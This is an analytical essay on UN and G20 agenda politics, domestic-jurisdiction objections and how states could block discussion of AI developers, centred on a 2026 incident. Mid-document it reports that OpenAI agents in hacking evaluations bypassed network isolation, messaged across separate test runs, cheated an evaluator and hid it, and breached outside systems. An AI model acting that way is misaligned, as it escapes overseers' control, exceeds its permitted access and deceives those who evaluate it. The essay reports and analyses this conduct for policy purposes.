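*Security Council Meeting on Northern Ireland, 20 August 1969* (1969), a confidential memorandum written two weeks later by the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations, explains how Britain got this result. British diplomats had lobbied in New York and in capitals including Moscow and Budapest. By the morning of the meeting, they expected Senegal to vote with them and Finland, France, the United States and probably Pakistan to abstain. They thought three more members would follow the American lead. That left at most six votes for putting the item on the agenda.

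The diplomats wrote that the American abstention was crucial because the United States traditionally voted to give every complaint a hearing. The State Department asked Britain not to tell anyone about the decision.

The legal argument did help. France and Finland readily accepted it, according to the memorandum, and there was a widespread feeling in New York that Britain was right about the law. But many delegations also felt that the Council should not ignore a member that brought it an urgent matter. Britain had formally told the president that a meeting was inappropriate, but soon saw that one would take place anyway. Its diplomats thought that they probably could not have stopped Hillery from speaking, and that they would have lost if they had opposed the adjournment.

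Britain's objection kept Northern Ireland off the agenda, but the issue was still raised in the chamber. Britain had a stronger case than the United States would have if Australia complained about an escaped AI agent. Britain was objecting to foreign soldiers on its own territory, whereas Australia would be complaining about what an American company's model did on an Australian server.

### Meetings without a vote

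Members who cannot get nine votes can meet informally. The usual format is the Arria-formula meeting, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. Any member can organize one and invite whomever it likes. The Council's rules apply only to formal meetings, so nobody can demand a vote on the agenda.

In March 2018, seven Security Council members wanted the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on Syria. Russia and China objected, and the agenda fell one vote short of adoption, with eight in favor, four against and three abstaining. Immediately afterward, the sponsors convened an informal Arria-formula meeting and he gave his briefing there, as Sievers and Daws recount. Such a meeting produces no decision and does not put the subject on the Council's agenda, but that matters little to a government that only wants other governments to hear about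 a company's safeguards.

### What the veto still covers

In 1945, the four governments sponsoring the San Francisco conference set out the limits of the veto in a joint statement, which the United Nations' *Article 27* reprints. They said that no single member could prevent the Security Council from considering and discussing a dispute or situation. The permanent members would need to agree on decisions beyond that point, because such decisions might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. These decisions included making recommendations and opening investigations, and an investigation could include calling for reports and hearing witnesses. The distinction is much like the one between discussing an AI developer and scrutinizing it.

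The Council applied both parts of the rule to Czechoslovakia in 1948, after the Communist takeover there. In March it voted 9 to 2, over Soviet objections, to put the complaint on its agenda. According to the United Nations record of practice on Article 35, some members observed that finding out whether the matter was domestic was part of the Council's work. In May nine members voted for a subcommittee to hear evidence and two again voted against, but this time the Soviet vote counted as a veto.

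For that veto to count, the Soviet Union first had to defeat the claim that the subcommittee was a procedural matter. Under the San Francisco statement, the permanent members could also veto the decision on whether something was procedural. A permanent member can therefore veto a decision to treat a proposal as procedural and then veto the proposal itself, which diplomats call the double veto.

The reach of the double veto has been disputed since the UN's first years. Some elected members argued that a statement by the great powers was not part of the Charter and could not bind anyone else. In 1950 the Nationalist Chinese delegate tried to use a double veto to exclude a representative of the People's Republic from a debate on Taiwan. The Security Council's British president ruled that the invitation was procedural, and his ruling stood. In 1959 an Italian president overrode the Soviet Union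 in the same way when the Council set up a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos.

In *Eight points on ‘preliminary question’ or ‘double veto’*, Sievers and Daws (2020) nonetheless regard it as firmly established that a permanent member can veto the preliminary question. They add that this veto has never applied to adopting an agenda, which everyone has always accepted as procedural. The United States therefore could not use a double veto to keep an item about OpenAI off the agenda. It could probably use one to block a subcommittee that would collect evidence about the company, although a determined president with nine votes could cite the Laos precedent.

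After the Council lists an item, a permanent member can still veto almost everything else. In January 2007, four months after listing Myanmar, the Council voted on a draft resolution urging the country's military government to free political prisoners and stop attacking ethnic minorities. Nine members voted in favor, but China and Russia vetoed it. Similarly, the Council agreed in 2005 to discuss the Zimbabwean government's demolition of slums, but China and Russia vetoed sanctions in 2008. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) finds that procedural votes have often concerned subjects on which a permanent member had already used its veto or later did.

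The Charter's one exception, Article 27(3), requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on measures for settling it peacefully. If Australia had a formal dispute with the United States over the Medicare breach, the United States would in theory be unable to veto a recommendation about it. But states have rarely followed this rule since 1960, and the United States could argue that the breach was a "situation" rather than a dispute between two governments.

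### The General Assembly

Proposed items for the General Assembly's agenda go first to its General Committee, which consists of the Assembly's president, 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of the six main committees. The five permanent members of the Security Council always hold five of the vice-presidencies, so the United States and China each have one vote on the committee. The committee recommends whether to include an item, and the Assembly then decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

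Most requests succeed. In a United Nations survey covering 1985 to 1999, all but seven of the 43 requests for new items on disputes or dangerous situations reached the agenda. The Assembly can also overrule the committee's advice, as it did in 1955 when it put Algeria on the agenda by a single vote.

The most notable failure to get an item onto the Assembly's agenda over a sovereignty objection concerns Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as its territory and Taiwan's status as an internal affair. In 1993 seven Central American states asked the Assembly to consider Taiwan's "exceptional situation", so that it could take part in the UN alongside China. The General Committee did not recommend adding the item to the agenda. Twelve states, mostly African and Caribbean, made the request in 1994, with the same result. Taiwan's allies tried some version of the request every year until 2008 and never succeeded.

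China succeeded because most governments recognize Beijing and the Assembly decided in 1971 that Beijing's representatives were the only lawful representatives of China at the UN, not because it has any special power over the agenda. To list the item, members would have had to reopen that question. The Assembly has made no comparable decision that the safety of American AI companies is a matter for the US government alone.

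Sponsors can also get around a refusal by raising the subject under a suitable item already on the agenda. In December 1989, after American troops invaded Panama, Cuba and Nicaragua asked for an item on the "grave situation" there. The General Committee did not recommend including it. The Assembly discussed the invasion anyway, under an existing item on peace in Central America, and voted 75 to 20, with 40 abstentions, to demand that the American forces withdraw. A delegate could similarly raise a developer's safeguards under the Assembly's existing items on information security or on science and technology.

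Small states have a particular interest in keeping this route open. When Chad asked in 1987 for an agenda item on Libya's occupation of part of Chad, several members wanted African governments to deal with the matter among themselves first. Singapore replied that refusing Chad would violate the Charter and damage the security of small states. The General Committee recommended including the item.

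Every year since the early 1990s, the Assembly has considered an item that names the United States and calls for an end to its embargo against Cuba. The United States describes the embargo as a matter between the two countries, but in more than thirty years it has never come close to getting the item removed. In October 2025, 165 members voted for the resolution, 7 voted against and 12 abstained, though the embargo is still in place.

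### The Human Rights Council and Xinjiang

The Human Rights Council provides the clearest modern case of a powerful state defeating a request merely to hold a debate. On August 31, 2022, the UN's human rights office reported that China might have committed crimes against humanity against Uyghurs and other Muslims in its Xinjiang region. Britain, the United States, Canada and several other countries then asked the Council to debate the report's findings at its March 2023 session. According to Daily Sabah's *UN human rights body rejects Xinjiang debate after Chinese lobbying*, they asked only for a discussion because they thought enough other countries would let that through.

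On October 6, 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on Xinjiang (GMA News, *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate*, 2022). Those voting against included Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates, all Muslim-majority countries. Those abstaining included Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Mexico and Ukraine.

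The American ambassador argued that no country, including her own, had a perfect record and that no country, however powerful, should be exempt from discussion. China's ambassador warned developing countries that any of them could be the next target. Indonesia said that it could not ignore the suffering of fellow Muslims, but that a debate without the consent of the country concerned would achieve little. Other governments could make the same argument about consent to oppose a debate on an AI company, without mentioning Article 2(7).

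China lobbied hard, according to news reports, and DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022) attributes the result to a rush of Chinese diplomacy. The sponsors lobbied too. What China promised or threatened in private is mostly unknown, so it is hard to say how many of the 19 were giving in to pressure and how many agreed with China that Western countries choose their targets selectively. The motion was only the second the Council had rejected in its 16 years, according to The New Arab's *UN body rejects historic debate on China's human rights record in Xinjiang* (2022).

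In the Human Rights Council an abstention does not count as a vote against, so the motion would have passed by 20 to 19 if three of the eleven abstainers had voted yes. The rule is stricter in the Security Council, where sponsors would need the votes of 60 percent of all members. The Human Rights Council must also hold a special session if a third of its members, or 16 of the 47, ask for one. The 17 governments that supported the debate could therefore have called a special session, though they might then have lost the vote on any resolution it considered.

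Since the defeat, governments and human rights groups have continued to raise Xinjiang at the Council under its standing agenda item for situations that need its attention. But they did not get a session devoted to the UN's own report, at which China would have had to answer its findings in detail.

### The G20 and summits run by their hosts

The G20 has no secretariat or voting rules. The country that holds the presidency chooses the year's themes, sets up the working groups, invites guests and drafts the texts. The other members can press for changes, and any of them can refuse to accept a declaration. A government can therefore most easily keep a subject off the agenda when it holds the presidency.

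The United States held the G20 presidency for 2026. When it announced its plans in December 2025, it reduced the program to three themes: cutting regulation, securing affordable energy and developing new technologies. AI belongs under the third, as something to promote. The safeguards that a developer places on its own models fit none of the three well, and the United States, as chair, could leave such an item off the agenda without having to object to it. It used its control of the guest list even more bluntly, by not inviting South Africa, a full member.

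That quarrel also shows that a member can lose its power to block a consensus text by staying away. In November 2025 the United States stayed away from the summit in Johannesburg and told the South African hosts that they could not issue a leaders' declaration without American agreement. The leaders who attended adopted one anyway, on the first day. Argentina said it could not endorse the text, but the host still presented it as the summit's declaration.

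Britain plans a different agenda for its 2027 presidency. The foreign secretary told the Security Council in September 2026 that it would cover AI's effects on jobs, children, cybersecurity, biosecurity, national security and financial stability, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. He linked this to work on common standards that would secure "transparency and access". Britain can put the subject before the leaders, commission papers on it and invite Australia's regulator without American permission, but the United States can block an agreed paragraph on access to developers.

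A chair that lacks consensus can publish its own summary of the meeting. In 2023, when Russia and China would not accept wording on the war in Ukraine, the Indian hosts of the finance and foreign ministers' meetings issued summaries in their own name that recorded who disagreed. Such a summary does not commit any state, but it puts the subject and the objection on record.

States have even less room to obstruct the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The host writes a declaration, and other governments decide whether to sign. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined, and France published the text with about sixty other signatories.

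### An item on safeguards at OpenAI

Suppose Australia, after the Medicare breach, proposes an agenda item called "Safeguards for unreleased AI models at OpenAI", and the United States objects in every forum that the subject is a domestic matter. The table shows what Australia would need to get the item on each forum's agenda and what the United States would need to keep it off.

| Forum | What the sponsors need | American power to keep the item out | American power over the result |
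|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes | None alone; six other members must vote no or abstain | Veto over inquiries, recommendations and orders |
| General Assembly | More votes for than against | One vote of 193, plus lobbying | One vote of 193; the result is only a recommendation |
| Human Rights Council | More votes for than against among 47 members | No vote in 2026, only lobbying | No vote in 2026 |
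| Global Dialogue | Nothing further; safe AI is already among its subjects | None alone | It can dispute the co-chairs' summary |
| G20 | A willing chair | Complete in 2026 as chair; limited in 2027 | It can refuse any agreed text |

In the Security Council, the outcome would depend on a few governments. The ten elected members in December 2026 are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Based on their statements about AI, the most likely supporters are Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and Panama. Australia would need three more votes in addition to these six.

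Even those six are uncertain, because most of them are American allies and the item names an American company. The United States would ask them to abstain discreetly, as it had abstained for Britain in 1969. China and Russia would face the same choice the Soviet Union did then. They would enjoy seeing a rival embarrassed, but they have spent decades defending Article 2(7), and voting for the item would help create a precedent for items about Chinese companies. The membership also changes in January 2027, when Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave. An item with this title would probably fail.

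A sensible sponsor would therefore choose a broader title. The Council held its September 2025 AI debate under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", and adopted that agenda without a vote. Under such a title, Australia could ask to speak and describe exactly what OpenAI's model did. To prevent that, the United States would have to oppose the whole meeting, and in 2025 and 2026 it chose to attend and speak instead.

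Australia's chances are much better in the General Assembly. Governments that depend on American technology or aid might abstain, but to block the item the United States would need votes against it, and it has recently found very few on AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States casting one of the two votes against. That vote concerned a general body rather than a named company, so the majority for an item on OpenAI would be smaller. The Panel takes no requests for agenda items. Its experts decide what to cover in their reports, and they have already covered OpenAI's escaped agents.

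The Human Rights Council poses the fewest formal obstacles, since the United States gave up its seat at the end of 2024 and cannot vote there. But Australia would have to present the safeguards as a human rights question, most plausibly one of privacy. OpenAI says it found no evidence that its model reached anyone's medical records, so members could reasonably reply that the matter belongs in another forum.

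Australia is a G20 member and can raise the breach at any meeting it attends. It would be speaking outside the program under the American presidency, but the British presidency might hold a session where the subject fits. Even then, the United States could keep any mention of OpenAI out of the final declaration.

### The same item about DeepSeek

If the company were DeepSeek, the formal rules would be almost identical, but the votes would probably change. China would be weaker in the Security Council than the United States because Western members have repeatedly been willing to list items over its objections, and it has seldom found the seven members it needs to withhold their votes. It came within one vote of doing so over North Korea in 2016.

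China would be stronger in bodies where developing countries hold most of the seats. It could repeat its argument over Xinjiang, that Western governments were singling out a developing country, and add that they wanted to hold back a competitor. It can vote in the Human Rights Council until the end of 2026, then must leave for at least a year because no state may serve more than two terms in a row, though most of its work in 2022 was persuading other members. In the General Assembly, it would need a majority of those voting to reject the item, which would be much harder than finding 19 votes in the Council.

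The sponsors would also have less evidence to offer. Both breaches that made this subject urgent in 2026 came from OpenAI's tests, and the company then published a good deal about them. Without a comparable incident at DeepSeek, governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel with China could say there was nothing yet to discuss.

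## What international bodies have discussed about AI developers since 2023

No government appears to have asked a UN body for an agenda item that names an AI company, so the votes over Xinjiang and Northern Ireland have no direct counterpart in AI. Governments have instead discussed developers under broad titles. But in September 2026, a panel created by the General Assembly published an examination of what went wrong inside OpenAI. The domestic-jurisdiction objection rarely appears in the record of these discussions.

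### Five meetings of the Security Council

Each of the Security Council's five main meetings on AI took place because the country then holding the rotating presidency chose the subject.

| Meeting | Convener | Opposition to the agenda | Closest it came to developers' practices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Russia questioned the subject; no vote | An Anthropic co-founder on the lack of testing standards | No agreed text |
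| December 2024 | United States | None voiced | The US secretary of state on American companies' safety pledges | No agreed text |
| September 2025 | South Korea | None voiced; Russia doubted the Council's mandate | Calls for audits and for governments to see what developers do | A statement by four members in December |
| September 2026 | France | None reported | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face on testing and the July breach | No agreement |
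| November 2026 | Latvia | None reported | Latvia's president on testing and incident reports | No agreement reported |

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the 2023 meeting, the Council's first on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told members that there were no settled standards for testing frontier systems, which made it hard for governments to hold companies to account.

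Only Russia questioned the UN Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and wanted specialists to study it elsewhere, perhaps for several years. The two host states, China and the United States, did not take his side. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

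The United States convened the second formal meeting in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. Secretary of State Antony Blinken declared the agenda adopted, and the automatic transcript published by the United Nations records no objection. Blinken had invited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the large models underlying AI products must go through rigorous testing and red-teaming, and that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk.

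Blinken then told the Council that American companies had promised his government to create tools, such as watermarks, to help people recognize AI-generated content, and to strengthen their cybersecurity to protect their models from hackers. He added that the G7, a group of rich democracies, had expanded these pledges into a code of conduct for developers around the world, which recommends tests to identify safety risks.

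A host state's sovereignty argument is strongest for the protection of models from theft, yet the host state's own secretary of state raised that subject before the Council. A later administration is free to reject international rules on model theft, but it would have a harder time arguing that the subject can't be raised there.

Yoshua Bengio made more direct demands at South Korea's debate in September 2025, before he became co-chair of the Scientific Panel. He told the members that governments "must have substantial visibility and control" over advances in AI, according to the United Nations transcript. He objected to companies making very important decisions behind closed doors, and he wanted more research on ways to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

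The Center on International Cooperation notes that France's meeting on September 23, 2026 was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It also came closest to discussing one company's practices. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described how OpenAI's agents had attacked his firm, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke.

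Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them, Xinhua reports. He also said that OpenAI had once slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the members that the danger of losing control was serious enough to concern the Council, not only ministries of economy or technology.

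In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a UN Security Council subcommittee that would have heard evidence about Czechoslovakia. In 2026 the Council heard from the victim of a breach and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company responsible. It did so without setting up an inquiry, and no member could have vetoed the speakers' appearance. But invited speakers decide what to disclose, and no one there could make Altman answer a question or hand over OpenAI's records.

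The American representative, Michael Kratsios, attacked global governance but still discussed the subject, describing how his government had worked with frontier labs to test and evaluate new models, MeriTalk reports. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, as saying that "tech giants" should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". His statement could also apply to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, although he probably had national law in mind.

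The UN summit ended without an international agreement on AI or a common limit on the pace of its development, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

Latvia's debate on November 24 had a different focus, "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) lists early warning, mediation and peacekeeping among the subjects. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, still called in his speech for testing models before public release, independent evaluation and sharing information about incidents, according to the Latvian news site Mixnews' *«Быть на шаг впереди рисков»* (2026). A rule requiring tests before public release would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because most of the activity came from a model that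 OpenAI used only internally.

Latvia and Greece had also set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security on October 23, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Русия среща нов противник начело на Съвета за сигурност* (2026). The group, which was due to first meet in November, lets the Council return to the subject without arranging a dedicated debate each time. Latvia's ambassador said the Council did not intend to create a global framework for regulating AI, which was a task for the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

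The Council has also discussed AI in less formal settings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* mentions another informal dialogue that members held on September 2, 2026.

The lack of objections is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to an agenda item with OpenAI in its title. But France had openly linked the 2026 meeting to that summer's incidents, so the United States knew what the meeting was about despite its broad title, and sent a senior official to speak.

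### The General Assembly

In March 2024, before it created the Scientific Panel, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote. The United States drafted the text, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution encourages governments to promote testing AI systems for risks while developers are designing and building them and before anyone uses them. It addresses all states and names no company, so only a reading of Article 2(7) as strict as Kelsen's would prohibit it.

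In September 2024 Russia tried to add the domestic-jurisdiction objection to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of the UN's aims that the General Assembly was about to adopt. An annex to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact, promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Russia's amendment said that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

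That majority is weaker evidence of states' views on Article 2(7) than its size suggests. Russia's amendment applied to the whole Pact and repeated a rule that already binds the UN, and many delegations presumably voted to protect a text they had spent months negotiating. Still, Russia failed to get even a debate on its wording, so a state that raises the principle at the last minute to reopen an agreed text can expect little support.

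On August 26, 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Global Dialogue, again without a vote. Panel members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may come from the same country or employer, so neither a host state nor a developer can fill the Panel with its own people.

The exclusion of military AI keeps the Panel away from autonomous weapons, as many governments wanted, but it could also help a host state limit discussion of models that have civilian uses. A company can sell the same model to hospitals and to a defense ministry, and the skills that let an agent break into a network are useful to both criminals and armies. A government could therefore argue that a model it uses for defense, including the safeguards around it, is outside the Panel's remit. No government seems to have made this argument about the agents that escaped from OpenAI, even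 though they were taking part in tests of hacking ability.

The United States objected most strongly in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 117 states voted in favor, including Russia, China and many American allies. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

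Lovelace's objection is the closest the United States has come to a domestic-jurisdiction objection on AI. She denied that the UN had the competence, which goes further than Kratsios's warnings about where dialogue might lead. But she was objecting to a panel that cannot regulate anyone or demand information, and hardly anyone agreed that such a body amounted to dictating. About 70 members did not vote, so the result was slightly less lopsided than it looks from the tally. Even so, the United States did not come close to stopping the Panel, and two Americans now serve on it.

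### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, the same month the Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) was published. The Dialogue is harder for a host state to obstruct than a conference that negotiates its final text, because a government that objects to a sentence in the co-chairs' summary can dispute it afterward but cannot delay the summary until the sentence is removed.

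By 2026, governments hardly needed a special forum to discuss AI. At the General Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. No agenda rule can stop a president or foreign minister from bringing up a company in such a speech.

The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that the Panel's findings on the OpenAI incident are expected to inform it. If they do, every UN member will be able to discuss a document about one American company's safeguards without any government having to propose an item that names the company.

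### The Scientific Panel examines OpenAI

The Panel published that document, its first thematic brief, on September 21, 2026, two days before France's meeting. It covered the escape of OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face. The Panel chooses its own topics, so no UN body had voted on whether to examine OpenAI. Governments did not approve the text either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The United States could oppose the Panel's creation in the Assembly, but once it had lost there, it could not vote on the brief's topic or amend the draft.

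The brief covers May to July, a longer period than the breach itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduces it on a page titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to that page, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

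About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication between agents. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that their activity also reached one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The Panel found that several of OpenAI's safeguards had failed at the same time. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's list of them as "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". All four are internal safety practices even in a narrow sense, because they concern how a company runs tests that customers never see.

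The Panel considered the obvious lesson to be that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried about how companies train agents. It thinks current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better network isolation would only partly solve the problem, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It said only that stopping this incident does not prove people will keep control of more capable agents.

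The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the safety group METR, and wider research. Much of this material existed because a victim had gone public and OpenAI, whose agents were by then notorious, had decided to explain itself.

For example, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach in Australia nearly six weeks before the Panel published its brief, but the public record available to the Panel did not yet include it.

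### AI safety and collective security

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in a press release that a local failure could spread to other countries. It therefore suggested that AI safety might now be a question of collective security, and not only of how companies govern themselves. Collective security, the principle that states treat a threat to one of them as the concern of all, is the central idea of the UN Charter, and the Security Council exists largely to put it into practice.

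Supporters of the common-concern view can now quote a UN-created body, but the phrase has no legal force. The Panel's members are independent experts with a mandate to assess evidence, and only the Security Council can determine that something threatens the peace. The 1923 opinion on nationality decrees also counts against the argument about cross-border failures, because under that opinion a matter can affect other states and still be domestic.

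The Panel's other reason was that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Airlines share accident reports for the same reason, since a fault that seems isolated in one country may also have occurred in others. This reason is more useful for defending discussion because it does not require proving that the United States broke a legal duty, or even that it has one. It also gives host states their own reason to take part, because they would learn about failures elsewhere.

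The Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems but made no recommendations, as its "non-prescriptive" mandate requires. Two days later, its co-chair, Bengio, told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The mandate therefore does little to limit the public debate, since the co-chair can still make recommendations elsewhere.

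UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement strongly supporting the brief and encouraged experts from frontier labs and AI safety institutes to engage further, since the Panel cannot summon them.

The American government does not appear to have answered the brief directly. Donald Trump told the Assembly the next day that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and mocked warnings that it could "kill us all". Kratsios told the Security Council that "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In the published accounts of their speeches, neither disputed the Panel's facts or its right to examine an American company. Not responding was probably sensible, because a formal protest would have publicized a document that contained no requests of the United States.

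### Corporate conduct or misaligned models

The sharpest published criticism came from people who wanted the Panel to be harder on OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel presented a company's failure as a technical mystery about its models. They say the system worked as OpenAI had built it, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing the rules weakly.

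Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The brief describes agents that "cheat" and make a "sacrifice" for the group. It explains that such words are shorthand for observable behavior, but Tucker and colleagues think it often departs from that meaning. They regard the agents' messages as plausible text given the training data and context, not as evidence of intentions. A reader who blames the agents may stop asking who designed the test and who decided how much to spend on securing it.

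They prefer to make companies liable for the damage. The brief discusses civil liability but focuses on the difficulties, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misconduct is already reason enough to act and does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

The criticism is partly unfair. The Panel found that OpenAI had neglected basic security, and in its note on wording it attributed the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Its worry about training also does not depend on agents having minds, because a training method that reliably produces systems that get around restrictions is dangerous however one describes it.

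Published logs and technical reports contain a good deal about what agents did, but much less about who approved the tests, what warnings staff gave or what deadline they were working to, and the Panel had no power to ask. A body in that position will tend to write about models, and the critics have noticed this in the Panel's work. The Panel chose the Hugging Face breach at least partly for a similar reason, because it was unusually well documented.

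A remedy based on corporate liability would leave the matter mostly to national courts and legislatures, above all American ones. The Panel's fiercest critics therefore favor an approach that leaves more to the host state than the Panel's talk of collective security does, though they would presumably accept this if American courts made OpenAI pay.

### The arrangement between the United States and China

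In September, while the UN was publicly debating OpenAI's agents, the two main host states, the United States and China, privately agreed to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents through a hotline. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow". Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on September 24, the day after France's meeting. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Xi called for stronger communication and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

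American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A hotline between two governments is faster than a UN meeting, and each side can share facts about a company that it would never disclose in front of 191 other states. Officials can also ask whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack before anyone retaliates, rather than in a debate three months later.

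The arrangement leaves a gap for countries outside it, such as Australia, which would not have been entitled to a warning about the Medicare breach. The hotline also depends on what companies tell their own governments, and OpenAI did not discover that breach until August. Above all, the two governments decide between themselves what counts as high-risk, and other countries cannot know what they left out.

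The arrangement is consistent with the national view, because each host state keeps control over its own companies and shares information only with a government that can share information in return. But if the United States has agreed to discuss its companies' safety failures with its main rival, it would need a reason other than sovereignty to refuse to discuss them with an ally whose systems an American AI agent had entered.

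### Discussion, scrutiny and decisions

Since 2023, sponsors have gone ahead with international discussions of AI despite objections from Russia and the United States. Russia questioned the Security Council's role and tried to insert Article 2(7) into the Pact for the Future, and the United States voted against appointing the Panel. However, the sponsors avoided a harder test by keeping company names out of their titles, and nobody knows how many of the 117 states that voted for the Panel would vote for an item about OpenAI.

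The Panel has scrutinized a developer's internal safety practices once, in its brief. The host state did not prevent this, but the material came from a company that had been caught and a victim that wanted to talk. If a developer kept an escape secret, the Panel would have nothing to examine. DeepSeek has not faced similar scrutiny, possibly because its practices are safer, it discloses less, or no foreign victim has had an incentive to publish.

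UN bodies have decided little about AI developers. The General Assembly has recommended testing in general terms, in a text that the United States wrote. No UN body has ordered a developer or a host state to do anything. An American or Chinese veto is not the reason, since none of the Security Council's first four meetings on AI led to a vote on a resolution about developers. Governments that wanted rules may have held back because they expected a veto, or they may not have agreed on what to propose. For example, Britain and France, which have vetoes and could have proposed a draft, did not sign the declaration that called for a new institution.

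## How host states can withhold what a discussion needs

The Scientific Panel could write about OpenAI's escaped agents because the company and its victim had already published so much. A delegate examining an escape that nobody had described would need the agents' activity logs, a plan of the test network, the alerts staff received and the messages approving the test. OpenAI holds all of these. The American government may hold some, but other governments usually know nothing until an agent reaches their own systems.

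Even the host state's legislators can lack the facts. The Center for AI Safety reports in its newsletter that, after the breach of Hugging Face, members of Congress had to write to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to find out more. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the view of digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad that only a few developers and their home governments can slow AI development.

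A host state that loses the vote on an agenda can still leave delegates with little to discuss. It has six main ways of doing this, and some work much better than others.

### Secrecy and classification

The clearest recent example comes from the United States. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order allows nondisclosure requirements on that access and says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

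According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House finished its AI framework by August 1 but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials planned to share the details only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that this left American allies unsure about the framework, including whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

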